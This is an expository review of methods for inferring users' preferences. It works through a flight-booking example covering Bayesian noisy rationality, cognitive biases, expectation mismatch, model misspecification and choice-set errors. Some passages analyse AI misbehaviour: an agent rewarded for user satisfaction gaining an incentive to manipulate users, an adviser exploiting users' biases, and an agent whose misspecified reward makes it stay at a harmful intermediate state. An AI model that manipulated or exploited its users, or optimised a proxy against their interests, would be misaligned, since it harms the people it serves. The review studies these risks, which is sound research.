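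*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent should influence the user deliberately. The agent tracks the state of the task, e, and the user's hidden internal state, p, which includes trust, expectations and comfort. Its reward has two parts, r_task(e, a) for progress on the task and r_sat(e, p, a) for the user's satisfaction, and the designer must decide how to balance them. A robot that notices a drop in trust might try to repair the relationship by slowing down and making its movements easier to follow.

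The proposal is a position paper with one preliminary study. Students were told to steer a walking robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who did not know the instruction judged the robot's competence. Their judgements followed the instruction fairly closely (correlation 0.69). A robot's behaviour can therefore change people's opinion of it, but the study did not examine whether it changes what they value.

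Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to raise trust for good reasons can also raise it for bad ones, a problem they call "influential inseparability". They reply that agents influence people anyway, and that a designer can limit an influence only if the model includes it, for example by capping how fast the agent may change someone's trust. Carroll and colleagues also think that leaving the influence out of the model does not solve the problem. But the satisfaction term, like the real-time rule, depends on the person's state at each moment, so an agent that maximises it has the same incentive to make people easier to please. The proposed limits are still future work, and until someone has built and tested them, a designer who adopts this model must find another way to decide which changes in the user the agent may benefit from.

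## Inferring utility with a model of how the user reasons

To correct for a user's false beliefs and planning errors, an agent needs a *user model*, which is an explicit account of how the user's beliefs, aims and errors produce the user's choices. The agent can then reason backwards from the choices to the aims. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the utilities that the user might have, and give each one a probability before seeing any evidence (its *prior*).
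2. Use the user model to calculate how likely each possible choice would be under each candidate utility.
3. Observe what the user does.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability it gave to the observed choice, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the new probabilities are the *posterior*.
5. Take the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior, or ask the user a question first.

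For step 2, most researchers assume *noisy rationality* in a specific form: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. For an option c and a candidate utility θ,

P(c | θ) = exp(β × U(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′; θ)), summed over all the available options c′.

The number β measures how reliably the user picks the best option. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and when β is large the user almost never errs. For flights, 1/β, the *noise scale*, is easier to interpret because it is measured in euros. A difference in value much smaller than the noise scale hardly affects the choice, and a much larger one nearly always decides it.

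Suppose the noise scale is 30 euros, and an hour is worth either 10 or 30 euros to the user, with equal prior odds. The user must choose between flight A (100 euros, 6 hours) and flight B (160 euros, 3 hours).

| | An hour is worth 30 | An hour is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | −280 | −160 |
| Utility of B | −250 | −190 |
| Advantage of B | 30 | −30 |
| Probability of choosing B | 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 | 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.27 |

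If the user chooses B, the probability that an hour is worth 30 euros becomes

0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

After the user chooses B a second time, the probability is 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or 0.88. The agent should now book B, which is better than A by about 23 euros on average. The agent also has less reason to ask, because knowing the true figure was worth 15 euros at the start but is worth about 8 after one choice and less than 4 after two.

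Now suppose the user wrongly believed, both times, that flight A takes nine hours. At 30 euros an hour, A would seem to be worth −370 to the user, which is 120 worse than B, so the user would choose B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. At 10 euros an hour, both flights would seem to be worth −190, and the probability would be 0.5. The same two choices now give less support to the higher figure:

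after one choice: 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.5) = 0.66

after two choices: 0.98² / (0.98² + 0.5²) = 0.79

A user who thinks A takes nine hours has a reason to avoid it even if they place a low value on their time. Choosing A anyway would therefore be much stronger evidence of a low value than the same choice by a user who knew the real duration. It would reduce the probability of 30 euros from 0.5 to less than 0.04, rather than to 0.27.

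The agent often won't know whether the user has the duration wrong, but it can infer the user's belief along with their utility. If it starts with a 50% probability that the user is mistaken, it has four combinations of belief and utility to consider. After the user chooses B twice, it assigns an 82% probability to an hour being worth 30 euros and a 67% probability to the user having the duration wrong. The agent could also tell the user that A takes six hours. If the user still picks B, the agent can use that choice to infer utility without discounting it for a possible mistake about the duration.

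### What else the user could have done

People reveal their preferences in many ways besides picking from a list. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the same formula covers most of them. For each kind of behaviour, the designer has to state the options the user chose from, which the user may never have seen written down. The designer also needs a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the agent can evaluate, because a utility function gives a value to a robot's path but not to a push or a button press.

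| Behaviour | Options the user chose from | What the agent evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on display | The path the user picked |
| Demonstration | Every path the user could have shown | The path the user showed |
| Correction | Every push the user could have given the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly towards the push, with the same start and end |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | What the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, or else its original plan |

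The options a user chooses from determine what the agent can learn. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal and may or may not cross a rug. If a user compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. The same is true of a correction that leaves the end of the path where it was. A demonstration can teach the robot about both, since the user could have shown a path that stopped short of the goal.

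The flight agent can learn from a cancellation in this way. Suppose it announces that it will book A, the user presses "cancel", and missing the trip would be as bad for this user as losing 220 euros. If the user values an hour at 30 euros, cancelling is better than flight A by 60 euros, and if they value it at 10 euros, cancelling is worse by 60. One press therefore raises the probability that an hour is worth 30 euros to the user from 0.5 to 0.88, as much as two choices of B did. But if the user cancelled in order to book B by hand, the real alternative to A was B, and the probability should rise only to 0.73. If A had already sold out when the user booked B, the agent learns nothing from the booking about what an hour is worth. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, the designer may get them wrong and so infer the wrong utility.

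The reward function a designer specifies can also be evidence of this kind. The designer presumably chose it over others they could have written because they expected it to produce good behaviour. An agent can therefore infer which utilities would have made that choice sensible, instead of taking the reward function literally.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice probabilities that fit this description, the formula gives those that add the fewest assumptions. People who settle for a larger shortfall have a lower β.

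### How noisy to assume the user is

The agent's confidence depends heavily on β. A single choice of B would have raised the probability that the user values an hour at 30 euros to 0.95 with a noise scale of 10 euros, but to only 0.57 with a scale of 100. If the true scale is 30, a user who values an hour at 10 euros still picks B about one time in four, and an agent that assumed a scale of 10 would then be 95% sure that the user values it at 30.

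Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. They prove that when a user makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true utility falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the user never errs, the true utility remains among the best explanations whatever β the agent assumes. An agent that assumes too low a β is therefore slow to settle on a utility, while one that assumes too high a β can become confident in the wrong utility.

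Ghosal and colleagues also tested a way to measure β. In a calibration phase, the user gives feedback on tasks for which the agent already knows the reward, so the agent can estimate how often the user errs. In simulated grid navigation, they used five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then five on an unknown reward. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the common default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Fitting β also helped when the users had systematic biases that the model left out, and in a study with real people. The agent has to measure β separately for each kind of feedback because comparing two paths is usually easier than demonstrating a good one. For very noisy users, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations.

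A lower β makes the agent more cautious about biased choices, but it doesn't help the agent identify the direction of the bias. Someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit makes the same mistake each time. If the agent assumes noisy rationality with any β above zero, it will conclude that this person wants to smoke once it has seen them smoke enough times.

### False beliefs and temptation

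*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds two kinds of systematic error into the user model. The first is false belief. The simulated user assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, updates them on new evidence, and picks options by their expected utility under them. The user who thinks flight A takes nine hours is a simple case.

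The second is *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard psychological model of temptation. The user multiplies the value of an outcome delayed by d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the user is. With k = 1 per day, the user prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is discounted to $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are about $3.44 and $3.23. When the 30th day arrives, the user changes their mind and takes the $100.

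Flights are similar, because travellers often pay now and travel later. Suppose an hour is worth 30 euros to a user with k = 1/30 per day who is booking a trip 60 days ahead. The discount factor is 1/(1 + 60/30) = 1/3, so when booking, the user treats each hour as costing 10 euros and will probably choose A. A patient user for whom an hour is worth 10 euros would make the same advance bookings, so the agent can't tell the two users apart from any number of these bookings. It could tell them apart from bookings on the day of travel, when the hours count in full and the impatient user would usually pick B.

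Users who discount the future in the same way can still plan differently, so Evans and colleagues distinguish two types. A *naive* user assumes that their future self will stick to the plan, while a *sophisticated* user correctly predicts that their future self will give in to temptation. In their main example, Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest route and ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid it.

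The agent then infers the utilities, the user's beliefs, the value of k, the noise and the type of planner together. Evans and colleagues start with all the values equally likely and calculate the posterior over a grid of combinations. Alice's walk implies either that she chooses very erratically or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

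Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those that people made from the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 subjects knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had already seen the walker go to the café twice. They rated four explanations of the next walk, and rated temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, subjects had none of this background and explained a route in their own words, with 31 explaining one route and 40 the other. Both the subjects and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation explains the route only for a narrower range of utilities.

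In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw someone visit the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, because the café visit involved a detour like Beth's. A model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. 54% of the subjects chose the café, with a reported margin of 7 points.

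That margin includes an even split, so the third experiment doesn't establish that people lean towards the café. The result does count against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since most subjects would then have said doughnuts. Because the walker is fictional, the experiments can test whether the model agrees with human observers but not whether it finds the walker's real preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

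### Learning about biases while giving advice

An assistant usually has to help before it has seen many of the user's choices. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, propose *AI-advised decision-making*, in which the agent suggests actions and the user decides. The agent starts with no record of the user and infers the user's utility and biases from their responses.

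Their user model consists of two noisy choices. The user first picks an action alone, then considers the agent's suggestion and switches to it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β₂ × gain)),

where the gain is how much better the suggestion looks to the user, including any errors in how the user sees the problem. Suppose a user who values an hour at 30 euros has picked A, and the agent suggests B. With a noise scale of 30, the user accepts 73% of the time. If the user wrongly thinks B also takes six hours, it seems 60 euros worse than A, and the user accepts only 12% of the time. A refusal should therefore make the agent consider that the user has misread the timetable, as well as that the user's time is cheap.

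The agent plans its advice by simulating many possible continuations. For each one, it draws a new utility and a new set of biases for the user from its current probabilities. This lets it account for what the user's reaction to each suggestion would reveal. If every kind of user would react to some advice in the same way, the agent learns nothing from the reaction.

De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on two tasks with simulated users. In the first, they planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half of the users had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, once users had made at least 18 decisions, those with the adviser had better trips than those with any of the methods that took over the planning. A version of the adviser that could also change the plan directly was ahead of those methods after 8 decisions.

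The second task was to manage stocks of three products for 50 rounds, with users who consistently overestimated or underestimated demand. These are the average rewards over 20 runs:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| User alone | 123.7 |
| Agent shares control but cannot give advice | 163.1 |
| Agent watches the user, infers the utility and takes over | 165.6 |
| Adviser that can also act | 175.0 |
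| Adviser | 185.5 |
| Agent takes over and knows the true utility | 187.6 |

In both tasks, advisers that assumed a fixed bias did worse than the one that inferred each user's bias. Better inference explains only part of that adviser's lead over the automated methods. De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of it to the user's ability to ignore bad advice, whereas an automated agent's bad decision takes effect. The user loses this protection if their bias makes the bad advice attractive.

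The simulated users also followed the same two-step model that the agent used to interpret them. The experiments therefore show that the agent can find the size of a bias when it is given the bias's form. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test an incorrect user model, and that anyone is unlikely to have a perfect model of people. They add that an agent with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases.

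### When the user mispredicts the agent

Users can also be wrong about the agent. Suppose a user who values an hour at 18 euros has seen only flights A and B. A is worth −208 to her and B is worth −214, so she asks the agent to book the cheapest flight. The agent finds and books flight C, which costs 80 euros, takes seven and a half hours and is worth −215 to her. Her request would have got her A if the agent had known only about the flights she had seen.

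This is *expectation mismatch*, which happens when a user states the wrong goal because they wrongly predict what the agent will do with it. An agent that knows what the user believed can work out what the request would have led to if those beliefs were true, and treat that outcome as evidence of what the user wanted. Here the user expected a six-hour journey for 100 euros, so the agent should ask whether a longer journey is acceptable before booking C.

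*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) turns this into an algorithm for tasks whose goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end. In its example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The user also suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but the user doesn't know that.

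The robot first simulates the suggested plan in the world as the user imagines it, where the robot can climb. This produces a list of facts: the tea is ready, it contains good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. Everything the user wants must be on that list. If the robot could make all of these facts true in the real world, it could do so without asking the user anything. But it can't climb in the real world, so it has to find out which facts matter to the user.

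It decides what to ask about partly by considering why the user's plan was so long. For each fact f, it finds the cheapest plan in the user's version of the world that would achieve the stated goal together with f. The probability that f belongs to the real goal is proportional to

exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of that cheapest plan|).

Making tea doesn't require a ladder, so the stated goal alone doesn't explain the user's plan well. The plan makes sense if the user wants good leaves or wants the robot to use the ladder. The robot asks about the ladder, learns that the user doesn't care about it, and looks for another way to get the good leaves. In this example, it needed an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8.

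Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, after deleting one condition from each goal and some rules from the user's version of the world. In 13 of them, the robot could achieve everything on the list and asked no questions. In problems about stacking blocks, where the lists were short, it asked nearly as many questions as a robot that asked about every fact.

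A reward function can go wrong in the same way. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user has confused the two, so a reward that favours the switch they believe is safe will lead the agent to the unsafe state. A reward that favoured the other switch would work, but the user would reject it as a mistake. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that satisfies the user's expectations both in the world as they imagine it and in the real one.

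This example depends on rewarding the agent for pressing a switch. The agent can't act once it reaches either end state, so it can't get any reward there. If the user could reward the agent for arriving in the safe state, the same reward would produce the right behaviour whichever switch led there. This is a good reason for designers to reward outcomes rather than the actions that are supposed to bring them about.

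Mechergui and Sreedharan's own solution is to infer which states the user expects the agent to visit or avoid. The agent finds the best policies for the specified reward in the user's model of the world. The user may want the agent to visit states that all of these policies visit and to avoid states that none of them visits. The agent then looks for a plan that satisfies all these possible expectations in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict.

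In five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the specified reward as evidence of the intended one, could not ask questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations per problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method guarantees that its plans violate no expectations, but only if the agent knows what the user believes about it and the user answers correctly. Both papers assume that the agent has this knowledge, though finding out what a person believes about an agent may be as hard as finding out what they want. Neither paper tests the method with real users.

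### Users who are still learning what they like

An agent needs a different kind of user model for a traveller who is still learning how much long journeys bother them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person when it sees their choices but not how much they enjoyed each one.

How well an observer can infer a person's utility depends on how the person learns. The person may be a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always picking the best option shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If each option's value lies between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

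However, the observer may never learn how much the user prefers the favourite. A user who always books flight B could be indifferent between the flights or could strongly dislike A. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how strong a no-regret learner's preferences are, however long the record of choices.

The other possibility is a noisily rational learner, who picks options according to estimates of their value that gradually become accurate. This person's occasional choices of the worse option reveal the strengths. If the user eventually books B 73% of the time and A 27%, the agent can run the formula backwards:

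noise scale × ln(0.73/0.27) = 30 × 1 = 30,

so B is better by 30 euros. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who does this with the whole record will have an average error that approaches zero, as long as the user's own errors shrink quickly enough. The guarantee is weak for options that the user hardly ever picks.

This calculation depends on knowing the noise scale. If it were 60 euros instead of 30, the same record would imply a difference of 60 euros. The results are mathematical, with no experiments, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that perfect noisy rationality is an unrealistic standard for people, since it requires an exact estimate of every option's value. The safest lesson for a booking agent is that it can learn from a very consistent user what to book today but not what to book when prices change, so it should ask about the trade-off before then.

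### Using trained networks for the inference

The assistant in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game can't list every candidate utility, as the flight agent can, because there are far too many possible houses. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network on simulated games to predict the human's actions and the reward that each action would earn, then searches over possible continuations to choose the assistant's actions. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, so placing a block gains points on average only if it probably belongs in the house.

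The best version of the standard reinforcement learning method built 7% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 27%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the standard method did worse because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time. AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. After training, the AssistanceZero assistant did just as well without the search, which suggests that its network had already learned most of what the search would have found.

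The assistant also learned to interpret corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others, though nobody had programmed it to do this. The assistant still depends on a user model, because its network has to practise with a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the most useful simulated humans combined imitation of recorded play with some planning ahead. Earlier work had relied on planning alone, which can differ a lot from how people play.

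AssistanceZero doesn't state what it thinks the player wants. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a multimodal language model, which can process both images and text, to do so. The model watches someone's actions and writes down several possible goals with a probability for each. The difficulty is that nobody has a large set of recordings labelled with what people were really thinking. *MindZero* avoids the need for labels by scoring the model on how well its hypotheses explain the actions:

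score = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | goal i) + log P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to goal i. A planning program or another language model estimates how likely the actions would be under each goal. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals.

For a given list of goals, this score is highest when the model's probabilities match Bayes' rule. In the flight example, after one choice of B, the score is −0.69 if the model gives 30 euros the Bayesian probability of 0.73, −0.81 if it gives 0.5, and −1.01 if it gives 1. Training can therefore teach the model to make the Bayesian inference in one step, without being given the user's real utility.

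Zhang and colleagues tested whether these inferences helped an assistant act in time. In a simulated household, the assistant watched a simulated person start a task, such as laying the table, and tried to fetch the right objects. Speedup is how much faster the person finished with the assistant's help.

| Model that inferred the goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before training | 2.3% |
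| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% |

In a simpler grid world, MindZero training gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two small models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave none. The goal inferred by the large models kept changing, so the assistant kept changing direction and never picked anything up. Zhang and colleagues ran the large models without extended reasoning because the assistant had to respond in real time, so the comparison doesn't show what those models could infer with more time.

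Removing parts of the method showed that keeping several hypotheses was important. The household speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the model could give only its single best guess, and to 5.2% without the term that rewards spreading probability across hypotheses. Removing the prior reduced the speedup only to 17.0%, but the prior also kept the model from favoring a goal that includes every object in the house. Such a goal makes almost any action look likely, and only the prior marks it as implausible.

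Twelve people then did four of the household tasks themselves. The trained model made them 19.7% faster and the untrained one 2.6%. Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster. Its difference from the trained model was not statistically significant, though a study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference. The assistant had to work out which objects the person wanted and where to put them. The study did not test whether it could work out how much the person would give up to get what they wanted, which it would need to know to choose between flights A and B.

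## Guarding against a wrong estimate

An agent that has seen too little of the user can improve its estimate of the user's utility by watching for longer, but if its user model is wrong, more observation may only make it more certain of a mistake. A designer therefore needs to know which mistakes more evidence won't correct, and how the agent should act when it may be making one.

### What behaviour leaves open

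The methods described so far all assume something about how the user reasons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without such assumptions, an agent can't work out the user's reasoning and utility together, however much data it has.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume that the agent knows the resulting policy, π = p(R), but not R or p. The agent therefore knows what the person would do in every possible situation and has nothing left to observe, yet any pair with p(R) = π is compatible with what it knows. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because one possible planner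 returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose a user always books flight B (160 euros, 3 hours) over flight A (100 euros, 6 hours). At least three explanations fit:

| The user | Rule for choosing | Utility of A | Utility of B | Better flight for this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and values an hour at 30 euros | Picks the best flight | −280 | −250 | B |
| Perverse, and dislikes saving time or money | Picks the worst flight | 280 | 250 | A |
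| Indifferent, and books B from habit | Picks B regardless | 0 | 0 | Either |

These explanations make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that discusses the result, points out that their relative odds therefore never change. If the agent starts out thinking the rational explanation 99 times as likely as the perverse one, it will still think so after a thousand bookings. This matters if the agent has to make the next booking rather than just predict it, because the rational user is better off with B and the perverse one with A.

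Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any compatible pair contains enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit explanation is almost that simple, since it consists of the policy plus a reward function that is zero everywhere. The perverse explanation needs only two more minus signs than the rational one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

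They also conjecture that any account of a person's biases that we would find reasonable is much more complex than the habit explanation. Even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable account would only be as simple as the habit explanation. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program.

### What can settle the question

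Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as an error. The agent can't learn these from observation alone. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it excludes the perverse user because it requires β to be positive.

It can also be enough to make the weaker assumption that the user prefers to pay less, other things being equal, and either always picks the flight they like best or always picks the one they like least. If the user then picks the cheaper of two three-hour flights, they must be picking the one they like best, since otherwise they would have picked the more expensive one. So if they always book B over A, they value an hour at more than 20 euros.

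A user's choices are hard to interpret when sensible people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A traveller who always buys the cheapest ticket may be thrifty or short-sighted, and assuming that people aren't perverse, as most designers would, doesn't help to decide which. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Some users would reject any assumption the designer made about such cases.

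Evidence of how a user reasons can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call instead of folding. She may want money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his hand is better. Both explanations fit her action, but they involve different reasoning. If we could see that she expected to win, based on the cards, and called for that reason, we would know that she wanted the money. However, we would first have to know how to interpret the steps in her reasoning.

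The user's words are easier to get. But speaking is also behaviour, and a perverse user might say the opposite of what they want, so an agent that learns from "I hate long flights" has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is very plausible, and most users would accept it more readily than a detailed theory of their biases.

A third option is to learn the biases from data. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase does this for noise, by giving the agent some tasks whose reward it already knows. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases in general from demonstrations on many similar tasks. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Data can show how large a bias is only after the designer has said what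 the user wanted in some cases, or has assumed that the user is close to rational.

### When the user model is slightly wrong

No practical user model is exactly right, so it matters how far a small error in the model can distort the estimate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for an agent with unlimited data. Suppose the agent assumes a user with reward function R behaves according to f(R), but the user's actual behaviour is g(R). The agent will infer a reward function R′ for which f(R′) matches the behaviour it sees, g(R). The error is harmless if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as R, or, by a weaker standard, if R′ and R always have the same optimal policies.

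Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates an error only if the user behaves exactly as the model predicts for some harmlessly altered version of their reward function. For the ranking of policies, they find three harmless alterations, which can also occur together:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, so that any bonus for entering a state is cancelled when the agent leaves it;
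- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Some errors about flights pass this test and others fail. Suppose the user's noise scale is 60 euros and the agent assumes 30. The user then behaves just like someone with a noise scale of 30 whose utilities are all half as large. An agent that can learn the weight of price will infer from a varied record of choices that the weights are 0.5 per euro and 15 per hour, which still makes an hour worth 30 euros. But if the designer has fixed the weight of a euro at 1, the agent can't make this adjustment. When the user picks B over A 62% of the time, the agent infers that B is better by 15 euros and that an hour is worth 25 euros.

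Now suppose the user books 60 days ahead and discounts the hours to a third, but does not discount the price. This changes the relative weights of hours and price, which rescaling the whole reward function would not do, so an agent that ignores discounting will infer a value of 10 euros an hour.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild misspecification can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that every user was noisily rational harmed the inference far more than the users' irrationality did when the agent knew its form. In one case, a short-sighted user went to the nearer of two rewards because it was the only one they could see. The agent concluded that the nearer reward must be worth nearly as much as the farther one,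 or more.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, they show that for any user model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a user whose choice probabilities are as close to the model as we like, and for whom the observed actions were the most likely ones, but whose reward function is very far from the one the agent infers. They do this by changing the user's behaviour at exactly the actions that the agent happened to observe. Real biases are unlikely to fall on exactly those actions.

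Their positive theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the user's real choice probabilities and the model's (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure), and c is larger when choices depend more sharply on utility. For the agent that assumed a noise scale of 30 instead of 60, D is about 0.028. If an hour is worth between 10 and 30 euros, c is about 0.0006, so the theorem limits the error to about 10 euros an hour. The actual error was 5.

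Hong and colleagues ran tests in simulated grids and a moon-landing game, some with demonstrations by real people, and found that small errors in the user model did not cause large errors in the reward. This is compatible with the work of Skalse and Abate, who set out to cover every way the model could be wrong. Hong and colleagues exclude some of those ways, and they give a simple navigation problem where their own assumption fails. They also measure the error in the reward parameters, not the harm it causes. An estimate of 19 euros an hour for a user whose real figure is 21 is close, but it leads the agent to book A when B is better. The results give a designer good reason to improve the user model, but they don't show that a model which predicts most choices is safe to optimise.

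### Options the user never saw

A model can describe the user's reasoning correctly and still be wrong about which options the user was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

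This mistake can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose an app shows a user only two poor flights:

| Flight | Utility if an hour is worth 30 euros | Utility if an hour is worth 10 euros |
|---|---|---|
| F: 150 euros, 7 hours | −360 | −220 |
| G: 120 euros, 9 hours | −390 | −210 |

The user, who values an hour at 30 euros, books F. With a noise scale of 30, an agent that knows what the app showed will raise its probability that the user values an hour at 30 euros from 0.5 to 0.64. If the agent instead thinks the user could see F, A and B, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Flight F is worse than both A and B at either value of time, but booking it is a much bigger mistake for someone who values an hour at 30 euros. Given a choice between A and B, the agent will then book A, although the correct inference would have led it to book B.

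Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the user could see the best option and by how the robot's list overlaps with the user's. They simulated robots that learned from one demonstration in small grids, with 24 cases of each type. In every type, the median robot did as well as it would have with the correct list. The average loss was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when the user couldn't see the best option and each list contained something the other lacked, as in the flight example. The other types averaged 0.23 or less. The largest losses occurred when the user's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, because the robot then learned the opposite of the truth.

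When the user could see the best option and the robot's list merely contained extra ones, the robot did very slightly better than with the correct list. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a long list. A longer list doesn't help much with the flights. Adding G to the agent's list raises the probability of 30 euros only from 0.17 to 0.19, because the agent needs to remove A and B, which the user never saw. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their lists at random, so their averages don't show how often real users miss good options.

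### Mistaking means for ends

Even when the agent knows the options and the user chooses well, the agent can misread why the user chose an option. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to separate the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which also counts what it leads to. If the user dislikes vegetables, an agent that confuses the two will serve more of them when it should look for healthier ice cream.

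They use a world of three states to show how much harm this can do. The common state has a reward of 0, the means −1, and the goal a large reward M. At each step in the common state, an attempt to move on has a small probability ε of taking the agent to the means. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/98. A full cycle takes 100 steps on average, with 98 in the common state and one in each of the others. The user gets −1 + 20 = 19 per cycle, or 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. Now suppose the agent's reward function is correct except that it gives 1 to the means, a twentieth of what it gives to the goal:

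| Policy | Average reward by the agent's function | Average reward to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving through the cycle | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Reach the means and stay there | 1 | −1 |

The agent stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result for the user. The error is this harmful because the agent can easily stay at the means but has difficulty returning to the goal. If ε were above 1/19, the agent would visit the goal often enough to prefer the full cycle.

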